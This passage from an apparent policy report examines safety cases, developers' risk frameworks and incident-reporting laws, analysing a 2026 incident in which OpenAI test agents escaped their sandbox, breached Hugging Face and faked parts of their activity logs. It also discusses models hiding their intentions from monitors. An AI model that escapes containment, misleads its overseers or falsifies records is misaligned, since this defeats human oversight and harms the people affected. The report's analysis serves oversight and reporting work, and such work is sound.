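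To estimate probabilities, which STPA does not produce, engineers in nuclear power and aerospace use probabilistic risk assessment. They trace sequences of events that could end in disaster and estimate how likely and how severe each would be. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero et al., 2025) presents a version for general-purpose AI, with a workbook for assessors.

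Assessors start with aspects of the system, such as its capabilities, specialist knowledge and access. They then model the pathways that could lead from these aspects to harm in society, working both forward from the aspects and backward from the harms. For each risk they estimate a likelihood and a severity, and they record their evidence and assumptions. They can combine theory with test results. When assessing unauthorised access to sensitive information, for example, they might use theory to identify possible routes and tests to find which ones the system can use. The workbook combines the estimates into a report card.

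This could help with shared causes because Wisakanto and colleagues want every assumption written down. They point out that the whole assessment may become invalid when assumptions about a system's behaviour or safeguards fail, and that current methods often leave these assumptions undocumented. If one person listed "the decoding library works" as an assumption for the filter and another listed it for the monitor, they would have recorded the common cause without having to look for one.

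Older forms of the method fit AI less well. An engineer assessing a power grid can list the generators, transformers and breakers, find the failure rate of each and combine the figures. Wisakanto and colleagues argue that neural networks don't divide into parts like this, and that an AI system can fail in ways its designers never listed. They compare the traditional assessor's task to modelling a control system that could rewrite its own logic while running. An estimate of β for one version of a model may therefore be too low for the next version.

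### OpenAI's proposal for training runs

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September 2026, gives early guidelines for training runs that use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results on practice tasks. OpenAI believes developers should have to prepare structured safety documentation before they continue any such run at the frontier. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits they will be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

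OpenAI's guidelines cover technical safeguards, operations and incident investigation. Several of them address compound risks, although OpenAI does not present them that way. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that, under the guidelines, red teams should attack every service a model could touch during training, such as an internet cache. Those services would have included the package service behind the July breach. The guidelines also call for developers to store transcripts where nobody can alter them and to keep a model's step-by-step reasoning hidden from automated graders.

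The guideline on graders protects both monitoring and alignment tests, which check whether a model reliably behaves as its developers intend. A model rewarded for reasoning that looks good may learn to hide its intentions. Monitors that read its reasoning would then miss misconduct, and its alignment test results could look better than they should. A safety case that treated these two layers of defence as independent would be wrong for the same reason as in the decoding example.

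Another guideline could stop a fault in one model from spreading to others. Developers should be able to trace every later use of a misaligned model, including to generate data or score other models' work, according to *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家. Two models that learned from the same faulty grader may share its blind spots, even if separate teams trained them.

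The proposal for automatic pauses would probably have done less in this case. IT之家 reports that, under the proposal, a run should pause if nobody acknowledges a high-priority safety alert within a set time. But OpenAI's staff did respond to the alert of 27 June. They mistakenly judged that the run could continue, and a timer can't correct that mistake. Several senior managers, each able to veto the run, would also review each safety case, but their review would come before anyone knew about such an alert.

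The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, welcomes the guidelines as far better than current practice but does not think following all of them would amount to a safety case for sufficiently advanced AI. He is also uneasy about the attempt to list the remaining risks. This is a fair criticism of any long list of good practices, because a company could follow every item and still have no argument that the safeguards together keep the risk low enough.

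OpenAI has since moved closer to making that argument. The September guidelines covered only reinforcement learning, not the later use of models, as the Indian Express notes. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), dated 18 November, covers training, use by employees and public release, and mentions safety cases among the company's new processes. OpenAI now trains frontier models without live internet access. It also has teams of its strongest models try to escape, or to contact agents they are supposed to be isolated from, which directly tests for one of the failures in July.

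At each stage, OpenAI evaluates whether the "combined protections are sufficient" for the model's capabilities and access. It describes these protections as layers, so that if one fails, others can prevent or limit the harm. The claim that the layers are sufficient together is the top claim of a safety case, and it depends on a claim like C for every pair of layers. OpenAI is right that having several layers makes it less dependent on any one of them, but how much less depends on what the layers have in common.

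### Revising a claim after an incident

Developers traditionally review a safety case at fixed points, such as before a launch. Under proposals for dynamic safety cases, they would connect each claim to monitoring data and incident reports, and revise the claim when new evidence contradicts it. *Safety cases for frontier AI* leaves open when and how developers should do this after deployment.

In the coding example, a report might describe a dangerous command that took effect and identify claim C as in doubt. One such event proves little, because the company expected about one in every 10,000 dangerous commands to take effect. But suppose nine out of 20,000 have got past both safeguards. If the safeguards were independent, the company would expect two, and the chance of nine or more would be only about 1 in 4,200. The claim's owner should then withdraw it, mark the top claim as unsupported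 and pause the run. Engineers could give the monitor its own decoder, repeat the tests and put a revised claim in the case.

Near misses would supply most of the data. Whenever the filter misses a command and the monitor catches it, the company learns that the two did not fail together. Mowshowitz wants developers to count an attempt as a misalignment incident even when a safeguard stops it. Counting these attempts would give developers many more cases from which to estimate β, in addition to warning them of problems.

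Naming the contradicted claim in each report would also help to connect reports. The stray note of 12 May, the alert of 27 June and the new message channel of 8 July all contradicted the claim that OpenAI's agents could not communicate. If three reports had named that claim, anyone who looked it up would have seen all three. This would have required OpenAI to write the claim down beforehand and somebody to realise that a stray note contradicted it.

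OpenAI has already made a revision of this kind, though it did not describe it in these terms. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that employees with limited access to a model for long tasks saw failures that the company's tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, improved the model's alignment, and added monitoring of whole sequences of actions. It then restored limited access. In a safety case, the failed claim would have been that the original tests covered the ways the model was likely to misbehave. Anyone relying on the same tests for another model could then have looked up that claim and seen that it no longer held.

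### Bias, weak numbers and secrecy

The people who write a safety case usually want the project to go ahead, so they may look for evidence that it is safe and stop when they have enough. This has happened in older industries. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had most likely reached a hot pipe. The aircraft had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the people involved had assumed it was safe anyway and had missed the danger.

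AISI's answer is to search for negative evidence too, by looking for counterarguments and having red teams attack the safeguards. It adds that a failed attack is reassuring only if there is good reason to think the red team was capable and had an incentive to succeed. OpenAI's guidelines include written dissents, in which staff imagine how a run might go wrong before it starts. Both measures should help, but OpenAI's dissenters and veto-holders all work for the company. Mowshowitz would also give vetoes to the board and technical staff, so that no single level of management holds them all. An outside reviewer whose pay does not depend on the launch would be a stronger check on a claim of independence, particularly if the claim would be expensive to give up.

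The numbers are also weak. A figure such as 10.8 in 10,000 can look like a measurement when it depends on a guess about β. AISI acknowledges that a full safety case for very capable models has to assume the results of experiments that nobody has done. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) finds a lack of stable scientific consensus, which better documentation cannot fix. *Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases* summarises expert opinion that comprehensive cases for catastrophic risks are unlikely for at least four years, partly because there is no agreed method.

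Wisakanto and colleagues suggest estimating risks in broad bands, such as powers of ten, where data are scarce. This may be enough for shared causes, because the difference between complete independence and a β of 10 per cent is about one power of ten. An assessor who knows only that β is nearer to 10 per cent than to 0.1 per cent can therefore still tell that the argument has failed.

Some claims in a safety case need no probability estimate. Ziosi and colleagues give "no single failure shall cause loss of life" as an example of a safety goal. A developer could set a similar goal for containment, that no single failure should let agents both contact each other and reach the internet. OpenAI's package service would have violated that goal regardless of how likely the failure was.

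Safety cases are also so specific that they can be hard to compare. A regulator with cases from five developers might find five different arguments and be unable to count how often a type of safeguard fails. Templates and common labels for claims would help. Every developer that relies on several safeguards makes some claim about their independence, so a regulator could ask each of them for that claim and its evidence without making them adopt the same argument. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for large AI developers, reports that some developers and outside researchers are exploring documentation inspired by safety cases, as well as ways to estimate the remaining risk that account for how well controls work together. If they choose different formats, the results will still be difficult to compare.

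The boundaries of the system are a harder problem. OpenAI can write claims about its own sandboxes, but not about exposed credentials or flaws at Hugging Face. If two companies' pricing agents raise prices together, each company may have a sound safety case for its own agent, and neither is responsible for the interaction. A developer can at least write down what it assumes about other people's systems, but the people who run those systems can object to a wrong assumption only if they can read it.

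Developers have good reasons to keep much of a safety case private. For example, a full account of which safeguards share a component would help attackers. AISI aims to publish its own sketches where it can, and to publish lessons from sensitive collaborations. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI's guidelines include public disclosure after incident investigations. Some experts think AI governance should prioritize transparency over safety cases, because an argument that nobody outside the company sees does little for public trust.

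Developers could publish the wording of the safety case's main claims, the date of its last revision and whether an incident led to that revision, in addition to any risk reports the law requires. This would give an attacker little help, but it would let another company see that a claim it also relied on had failed elsewhere. Developers could give the test results, the designs and the list of shared components to a regulator or an independent reviewer in confidence.

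## The view that developers should keep their own formats for now

Developers could publish the main claims of their safety cases without agreeing on how to divide up risks. Each large developer already has its own system, set out in a frontier AI framework, which states what extreme dangers the company looks for, how it tests for them, and what it will do if a model turns out to be too capable. The argument for keeping these separate systems is that nobody yet knows enough to write a detailed common format that would still be useful in two years.

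Most arguments for this view come from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and from researchers at the University of Oxford and their co-authors. Neither group opposes common standards in the long run. The Forum's members would have to file any compulsory reports, so they have an interest in keeping the requirements narrow.

### The case for waiting

Ideas about which risks matter change quickly. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety* lists four versions of the company's framework between May 2024 and April 2026. The first covered autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine-learning research, according to AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0*. The company had added harmful manipulation by September 2025, when *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) announced the third version. Five months earlier, OpenAI had instead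 moved persuasion out of its framework and left it to other company rules, according to *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. Anyone drafting a common list in the summer of 2025 would have had to guess whether to include persuasion and manipulation.

Standards bodies work much more slowly. Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues (2025) note in *Safety Frameworks and Standards* that the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) reviews its standards every five years, and that its electrotechnical counterpart, the IEC, may take three to twelve years. If ISO had adopted Google's first list in 2024, it would not have reviewed the list until 2029.

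The terms are also unsettled. Ziosi and colleagues point out in their 2026 paper on open problems that "threat modelling" in cybersecurity means working out what could attack a system, but AI developers sometimes use it to mean working out how a system could harm others. Two companies could therefore both fill in a "threat model" field correctly, with one describing dangers to its system and the other describing dangers from it. The Forum's issue brief on information sharing and incident reporting warns that companies will interpret vague definitions differently, making their reports impossible to compare.

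A premature list could also direct attention to the wrong risks. Ziosi and colleagues cite a 2023 warning by Koessler and Schuett that a taxonomy based on little data may seem more complete than it is. A list from early 2025 would probably have included bioweapons and cyberattacks but not agents that leave each other notes in a package service, and a safety team that had covered every item might reasonably have thought it had finished.

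The last argument is that filling in forms takes time away from finding out what happened. The Forum comes close to saying this in its brief, where it argues that if a deadline assumes the investigation is over, companies will either send unreliable reports or face unrealistic demands. The July breach supports the point about deadlines. On 5 July 2026 OpenAI's staff were dealing with an outage and did not realise the message board was significant, so a detailed form due that week would probably have given the wrong cause.

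But the Forum objects to timing and broad definitions, which doesn't show that filling in forms takes time away from investigating incidents. Ziosi and colleagues cite research that found only a small fraction of reported AI incidents led to any visible response. This suggests that many reports achieve little, which is a different problem. Letting companies file a short first report and correct it later would meet most of the objection about deadlines.

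### The Forum's risk categories and thresholds

The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) describes what the frameworks of its six members had in common by June 2025. The members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Each framework covers at least two of three domains:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats:** AI makes it easier to develop weapons of mass destruction.
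- **Advanced cyber threats:** AI makes it easier to attack critical infrastructure and other systems.
- **Advanced autonomous behaviour:** AI pursues aims that people did not intend, or speeds up AI research so much that safety work and governance fall behind.

The Forum considers frameworks most valuable for risks with four features. The model adds to the danger from existing tools such as search engines. The harm would be severe, such as many casualties or tens of billions of dollars in damage. There is a credible route to the harm, and the harm would be sudden or potentially irreversible.

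These features fit a bioweapon well but would leave out many compound risks. For example, if a widely used recruitment tool marks down applicants from one district, the harm builds up slowly and without a catastrophe. The Forum does not suggest ignoring such problems, and says that many developers have broader policies for them. But those policies do not usually decide whether a company may release a model.

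Developers then apply two thresholds. The first is an ability that could enable extreme harm if the company released the model without further safeguards. Meta gives the example of PhD-level proficiency in biology. Once a model crosses that threshold, the company asks whether its safeguards reduce the risk enough to continue training or release the model.

To answer, the company needs a baseline. It can compare the risk with a fixed point, such as the world in 2023, or ask how much its model adds to what people can already do. The Forum warns that the second method can lead to "risk creep", where many small increases add up.

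Suppose every developer may release a model that raises the yearly risk of some attack by up to 5 per cent. If each developer measures the increase from the risk level just before its release, twenty releases that each add 5 per cent could all pass, and together they would multiply the original risk by 1.05²⁰, or about 2.65. If developers all measured from the same fixed starting point, the second of these releases would fail, because the total increase would be 10.25 per cent. This gradual rise, known as risk creep, is itself a compound risk, since no single release causes it.

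### How four developers divide risks

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), still in use in August 2026, has three "tracked" categories, which can trigger safeguards, and five others that OpenAI is still researching. OpenAI wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out a critical level of cyber ability in its Astra model. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* reached version 3.1 in April 2026. The rows for Anthropic and Meta describe their 2025 frameworks, which may have changed since.

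| Developer | Main risk categories | Levels | Baseline in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, version 2 | Biological and chemical; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement | High and Critical | The risk the model adds |
| Google DeepMind, version 3 (revised 2026) | CBRN; cyber; harmful manipulation; machine-learning research; misalignment | Critical Capability Levels, with earlier "tracked" levels since 2026 | Partly other widely available models |
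| Anthropic, 2025 | CBRN; AI research and development | Numbered AI Safety Levels | The world in 2023, for the first assessment |
| Meta, 2025 | Cybersecurity; chemical and biological | Moderate, High and Critical | Whether the model makes a new outcome possible |

None of these categories is a combination of risks. Ziosi and colleagues found in 2026 that developers' frameworks mostly have them accept or reject risks one at a time, and either lack a method for adding risks up or leave it implicit. It is also unclear whether one unacceptable risk should make the whole model unacceptable.

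OpenAI's framework partly links cyber risk to misalignment. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out that cyber is the only category that also triggers safeguards against misalignment. This makes sense, because a model that is good at hacking is more dangerous if it might hack on its own initiative. Google's latest revision does not seem to add a similar link. According to the newsletter *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, the revision's two main changes were to track some risks earlier and to require stricter security against misuse.

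The July breach shows why linking only two categories is not enough, since it involved cyber ability, long-range autonomy and the undermining of safeguards. The last two were among OpenAI's research categories, which had no thresholds. Even with thresholds for all three, a model could stay below each one and still be dangerous when a thousand copies work together.

OpenAI's criteria for tracking a risk may also exclude emergent risks, because a company that tests one model at a time cannot measure them. According to the Oxford comparison, a risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either sudden or impossible to remedy.

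### Developers' frameworks and international standards

Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues compared the 2025 frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta with international standards on risk management and product safety. One of these standards, ISO/IEC 23894, applies general risk management to AI and recommends that organisations consider how they will take account of "combinations and sequences of multiple risks". The companies' frameworks instead set separate thresholds for each risk.

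The standards also describe how to look for risks, while the frameworks tend to start from a fixed list. Several companies call their risk assessment "holistic", but Ziosi and colleagues found that the companies did not clearly explain the term.

Risks are also hard to add together because developers mostly describe their thresholds in words and rarely say how likely or severe the harm would be. Aviation regulators, by contrast, allow less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Nobody outside an AI company can tell whether "High" in biology is as dangerous as "High" in cybersecurity, so two "High" ratings can't be combined into a meaningful total.

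The frameworks are better in other respects. Some developers run a quick test first and a thorough one only if the quick test raises concern, a practice general standards rarely mention. Some frameworks also provide for incident reporting and stress tests by outsiders. The standards predate general-purpose AI and can be too abstract to apply, so the comparison recommends combining them with the frameworks.

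This is only partly a reason for developers to keep their own formats. A detailed list of risks might well be out of date within a year, but the question about combinations and sequences would still apply, and developers could answer it in their own terms now.

### Whether waiting would settle the open questions

The 2026 paper lists 39 unresolved problems in managing the risks of frontier AI and sorts them by cause. Only eight arise because scientists or engineers disagree. Another 19 arise because AI does not fit established risk management methods, and 12 because people have not put into practice what they broadly agree on.

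The case for waiting is strongest for the first eight, where anyone who fixed a detailed method now would be guessing. They include how to build risk models that capture how risks depend on each other, which is central to compound risk. Ziosi and colleagues put adding up risks in the second group, because the usual methods may not work for harms as different as a cyberattack and a loss of privacy.

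But they put a consistent definition of serious incidents in the third group. More research alone is unlikely to solve that problem. Companies and regulators have to choose a definition, and the longer they wait, the more reports will need reclassifying.

### What developers have agreed on voluntarily

Developers have converged to some extent without a formal standard. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found arrangements for accountability and for updating the policy at 12 developers, and conditions for halting development at eight. But this shows only that their policies have similar parts. Two companies can both have conditions for halting development, and those conditions can differ.

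The Forum's members went further in March 2025, when they signed an agreement to share safety information. It covers three kinds:

- **Vulnerabilities**, such as a prompt that gets past a model's safeguards.
- **Threats**, such as signs that a particular group is trying to steal or manipulate models.
- **Capabilities of concern**, including CBRN, cyber offence and model autonomy.

Members may use what they learn only for safety and security, for example to improve tests, safeguards or incident response plans. The Forum's brief says the first year led to "concrete safety and security improvements", but gives no figures or examples that an outsider could check. The Forum plans to admit other frontier developers and to explore sharing with governments. It told NIST's workshop in May 2026 that it has no role in compulsory incident reporting.

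The brief argues that near misses and early warnings usually belong in a voluntary channel like this one. The stray notes that OpenAI's agents left in May might have qualified as a sign of model autonomy, and other members could then have checked their own logs. However, the weakness was in a package service rather than a model, so it doesn't fit the three categories well. Hugging Face is not a member and would have received no warning.

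The OECD runs a broader scheme, the reporting framework for the Hiroshima AI Process. It grew out of a code of conduct for advanced AI that the G7 agreed on under Japan's presidency in 2023. Companies volunteer comparable information about their safety practices and can update it every year. In May 2026 the OECD launched a shorter version for smaller firms and for companies that deploy other people's models. More than 50 companies have pledged to complete it, according to the trade site IT-Online.

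A company that has pledged to report may not have finished a report. The framework also collects descriptions of practices, not events. A company could explain in its annual entry how it monitors agents, but that entry would not replace a report that some agents had built a message board in May.

### Risks that cross developers

Critics can reply that separate formats hide risks that involve several developers. Risk creep is the clearest case. In 2025, Anthropic measured risk relative to a fixed year, while OpenAI measured the risk each model added, so nobody could combine their results to find the total. The Forum accepts that common practices would help with this.

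The frameworks also depend on each other, though none of them describes how. OpenAI's framework allows it to lower its requirements if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that doing so does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, then announce the change and remain more protective than the rival. Anthropic's 2025 policy had a similar clause, and Google said its measures might depend on what others adopted. One careless release could lead several companies to loosen their safeguards in turn. Each company would record this cascading failure across the industry as a single decision that followed its own rules.

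Supporters of separate formats can answer that people at six companies can talk to each other. For a new jailbreak or odd agent behavior, this is probably faster than filling in a form, and the Forum's channel exists for this purpose. Talking becomes much harder as more companies take part, and so does translating between formats. Six formats need 15 translation tables to connect every pair, which a few specialists could maintain. Fifty formats would need 1,225, whereas a common core would need only one table per company.

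The case for waiting is good for detailed risk categories and thresholds but weak for basic facts such as the date, the systems involved and what they did. These facts do not depend on anyone's threat model, and analysts can re-sort them when the categories change. Developers can also keep their own categories and still answer questions set by others. In May 2026, for example, OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework, which applies parts of its Preparedness Framework to the requirements of California's law and the EU's code of practice.

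## Whether reporting laws cover compound events

California and the EU already require AI developers to report certain incidents, and New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Most of these duties apply only after serious harm, and they treat each incident separately, so they usually don't cover the early signs of a compound event. The laws therefore don't provide a ready-made common core for reporting compound events.

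### What the four sets of rules require

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, has applied since January 2026. Frontier developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) within 15 days of discovering it. If somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. Four kinds of event qualify:

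- theft of a model's weights, or tampering with them, that results in actual harm such as injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model's use of deception to get round its developer's controls or monitoring, if this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and happens outside a test meant to elicit such deception

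Only the last category can apply before anyone is hurt. According to an analysis for the California Assembly (2025), late amendments to the bill narrowed some of the categories to events that cause harm and cut the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, attributes the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry.

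California's law is partly a way to gather evidence. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment, explains that the state trusts companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, while officials check their claims. Lawmakers can then base later rules on this evidence. The reporting threshold matters because officials learn nothing from events below it unless a company reports them voluntarily.

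New York's RAISE Act largely follows California's law after amendments, but gives developers only 72 hours to report. Illinois has adopted a similar framework.

The EU has two separate sets of reporting duties. The AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents, and companies can sign a voluntary code of practice that explains how. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* gives deadlines that depend on the event: two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. Companies then update the report every four weeks and file a final version within 60 days of resolving the incident.

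Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, to report serious incidents. A serious incident is one that "directly or indirectly leads to" death or certain other serious harms (quoted in DLA Piper, 2025). Article 73 was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, entered into force a few days earlier. It postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, National Law Review, 2026). Since Article 73 concerns only high-risk systems, it will probably have little practical effect until those duties apply.

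The European Commission published draft guidance and a reporting template for Article 73 in 2025 and took comments until 7 November. It appears not to have issued a final version. The Commission wants the rules to align with the OECD's common reporting framework.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU code of practice | EU AI Act, Article 73 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Frontier developers, to Cal OES | Frontier developers, to the state | Signatories that provide the most capable general-purpose models, to the EU AI Office | Providers of high-risk systems, to national authorities |
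| Trigger | Four kinds of incident, three of which require harm | Similar to California's | Serious harm, or a serious cybersecurity breach | Serious harm that a system caused directly or indirectly |
| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days | 2, 10 or 15 days |
| Contents | Date, reason it qualifies, short description, any link to internal use | Similar to California's | Dates, harm, chain of events, model, response, root causes, related patterns | Fields in the Commission's draft template |
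| Near misses | No | No | Only as background to a serious incident | No |
| Internal use | Yes, plus regular summaries of risk assessments | Yes, plus risk reports | Covered in risk reports, but less clear for incidents | Mostly no, because it covers systems on the market |

The code of practice comes closest to a usable basis for reporting compound events. A signatory has to describe the chain of events, the failures of its safeguards, and any related patterns it has noticed, including data on near misses. California's form has only four short items, and a developer could satisfy it without mentioning that two safeguards failed for the same reason.

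However, even the code starts from a single company's model. Nannini and colleagues point out that EU law regulates a model and an agent built on it separately, and that different companies may be responsible for each. Suppose a recruitment firm's agent rejects hundreds of qualified applicants because of a flaw in the underlying model and a badly written prompt. Once both sets of duties apply, the model's developer might report to the AI Office and the recruitment firm to a national authority. Each company could accurately report its own part of the failure without either authority seeing both parts.

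### How the laws applied to the Hugging Face breach

At a hearing on 10 August 2026, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, said the breach "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53. The agency later told Mission Local (2026), a San Francisco news site, that the law is not meant to require reports of every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the law didn't apply because the breach caused no deaths, injuries or catastrophic damage, and because the law excludes the kind of safety evaluation that OpenAI was running.

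The first reason rules out three of the four triggers. OpenAI lost control of its agents, but under SB 53 a loss of control counts only if someone is hurt.

The second reason is weaker. The exclusion applies only to the deception trigger, and only to tests meant to elicit deception, whereas ExploitGym tests hacking. Mission Local reports that METR's investigators found agents had faked parts of their own activity logs, which looks like an attempt to mislead whoever was monitoring them. Cal OES could still reasonably decide that this didn't show a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Snow spoke 16 days before OpenAI and METR published their detailed reports, so he may not have known about the faked logs.

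GovAI reports that OpenAI notified the EU authorities. The text of the notice does not appear to be public, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI considered the breach a reportable serious incident or volunteered the information. They also can't tell whether the notice mentioned the warning signs in May and June.

The code's trigger for serious cybersecurity breaches includes cyberattacks, so it fits the break-in much better than anything in SB 53. Whether it applies is still arguable, because the AI Act regulates models that companies put on the EU market, and the main driver of the attack was an internal research model. Article 73 would not have applied even if it had been fully in force, because an agent being tested for its hacking ability is not a high-risk system under the Act.

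OpenAI connected its agents to Hugging Face on 20 July. If each law had applied and its reporting period had started that day, a report would have been due on 23 July in New York, 25 July in the EU and 4 August in California. OpenAI told the public on 21 July, so none of these deadlines would have made the news public sooner.

An earlier report would have been more useful. On 5 July OpenAI found that agents had gained administrator access to its package service. If that alone counted as a serious cybersecurity breach under the EU code, the first report was due on 10 July, one day before the agents got into Hugging Face's production systems, but the AI Office would have had to read it and act overnight to stop them. None of the four sets of rules would have required a report on the stray note of 12 May or the alert of 27 June.

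Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an earlier, stronger California bill, SB 1047, in 2024. It would have required annual outside audits and a way to shut models down. Its sponsor, state senator Scott Wiener, believes it would have covered the breach, though nobody can test this now. OpenAI opposed SB 1047 but has since asked California to strengthen SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

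In September 2026 Newsom signed two more laws, which set standards for independent AI audits and create a state registry of auditors, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. The laws may help officials check what companies tell them, but they don't lower the threshold for reporting an incident. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee and wrote one of the two laws, said at the August hearing that it was unclear whether any company was complying with SB 53.

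### One system and one occurrence

*EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* (Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz, 2026) makes the sharpest criticism of the EU's draft guidelines, arguing that the Commission wrote them for incidents with one AI system, one occurrence and a simple line from cause to harm.

It can be hard to find a single culprit when systems react to each other. Like Hammond and colleagues, the critics cite the price rises at German petrol stations, and they add that researchers have reported something similar among large online retailers in the Netherlands and Belgium. Each retailer could truthfully say that its software had worked as intended.

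Harm can also build up over many small steps. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a state-linked group had used its Claude model in a large cyberattack. The attackers divided the operation into tasks that each looked innocent, and Claude carried them out without being told their purpose. Fernández Ashman and colleagues believe such an attack would not clearly be reportable under the draft, because no single task was the incident.

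They want the Commission to make three main changes:

1. State explicitly that unexpected behaviour can arise from interactions between AI systems as well as from one system alone.
2. Include cumulative, systemic and non-physical harm from several occurrences, such as effects that compound across digital infrastructure.
3. Let users, researchers, civil society groups and whistleblowers report incidents, with confidential channels for those who need them.

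The third change would matter most for emergent risks, which a company that sees only its own agent may not notice.

The Act leaves room for the first two changes. It covers incidents that a system causes "indirectly", which could include harm that happens through another company's system. The Commission could therefore include such harm in its guidelines without an amendment to the definition.

But better guidelines would not bring all of the critics' examples under Article 73. It applies only to high-risk systems, and the Act's list of high-risk uses does not include setting petrol prices or trading shares, so the German price rises and the 2010 stock market crash would probably stay outside it however the Commission worded the guidelines. The critics' example of attackers feeding false data to AI systems that run a power grid is more likely to be covered, because the Act treats critical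 infrastructure as high-risk.

### When an incident should cross borders

Even an authority that receives a report has to decide whether to pass it on. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, designed a procedure for deciding when an AI incident needs an international response. They drew on rules from public health, finance, nuclear safety and other fields, and reduced 27 possible considerations to eight questions:

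1. Was AI a causal factor?
2. Do existing rules exclude the case, as some do for military uses?
3. Is it one of a few events that always warrant escalation?
4. Does it share a root cause with earlier incidents?
5. What kind of harm occurred, and how severe was it?
6. Does containing it require countries to work together?
7. Has it done permanent damage in one country that affects others?
8. Was it a near miss that revealed a weakness elsewhere?

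They then applied the questions to ten incidents. Five warranted escalation, two warranted an alert to other countries, and three warranted no international action. The procedure worked best when a severe event had a clear beginning and AI had an identifiable role. Harm that built up gradually was harder to assess.

The third and fourth questions are the most useful for compound events. The third is based on a World Health Organization rule that member states must report any case of smallpox, even without an outbreak. The AI equivalents are help with weapons of mass destruction, theft of model weights and loss of developer control. Gomez and colleagues did not examine the Hugging Face breach, but it would easily have counted as loss of developer control. The agents' access to the internet in May might have counted too.

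The fourth question lets authorities assess small incidents together. EU rules already require banks to combine computer failures that share a root cause. Under the same principle, OpenAI would have combined the stray note, the June alert and the July outage, because all three involved the package service.

By contrast, SB 53 applies its threshold for catastrophic damage to a single incident. Suppose that agents at ten companies exploit the same flaw on different days and each cause $200 million in damage. The total would be $2 billion, twice California's $1 billion threshold, but each incident would fall below the threshold. No company would have to report under that trigger unless officials treated the ten incidents as one.

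Some harms never form a distinct incident. OpenAI has estimated that about 0.07 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users, roughly 500,000 people, show possible signs of psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts, and this did not begin on any particular day. If the law required a report whenever such harm existed, the duty would apply permanently and officials would learn nothing new from the reports. The duty would never apply if the law required a single discrete event.

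Gomez and colleagues suggest an approach from banking, where firms track fraud losses against a normal level and raise an alarm when losses exceed an agreed tolerance. If the share of users affected rose from 0.07 to 0.10 per cent on a service as large as ChatGPT, that would mean more than 200,000 additional people, and a developer could report the increase. Companies would first have to measure the same thing. OpenAI and Anthropic have both published figures on users' wellbeing, but they define the problem differently.

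The results need some caution because Gomez and colleagues tested their own procedure on only ten cases, and they acknowledge that other assessors might have reached different answers. They also say that two cases, sexualised deepfakes made with the chatbot Grok and psychological harm from chatbots, qualified for escalation once they added up the individual harms, even though, by their own account, neither case reached the required severity in any single category. Each scored three out of five in several categories, but the procedure has no rule for combining those scores, so anyone who applied the written rules strictly might have reached a different result.

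Their criticism of the existing laws is stronger, because it doesn't depend on the scores. Developers can often see the dangerous behaviour but not the resulting harm, because it happens on somebody else's systems, and the victims don't know what caused it. A law that requires a report only once harm is confirmed therefore relies on information that the company with the duty to report may not have.

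### GovAI's seven recommendations

GovAI, a research organisation, responded to the breach with proposals for both US states and the EU. Its policy brief of September 2026 recommends that governments:

1. extend compulsory reporting to near misses
2. include incidents during training, evaluation and internal use
3. require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses
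4. require more reliable ways to identify whose agent was responsible
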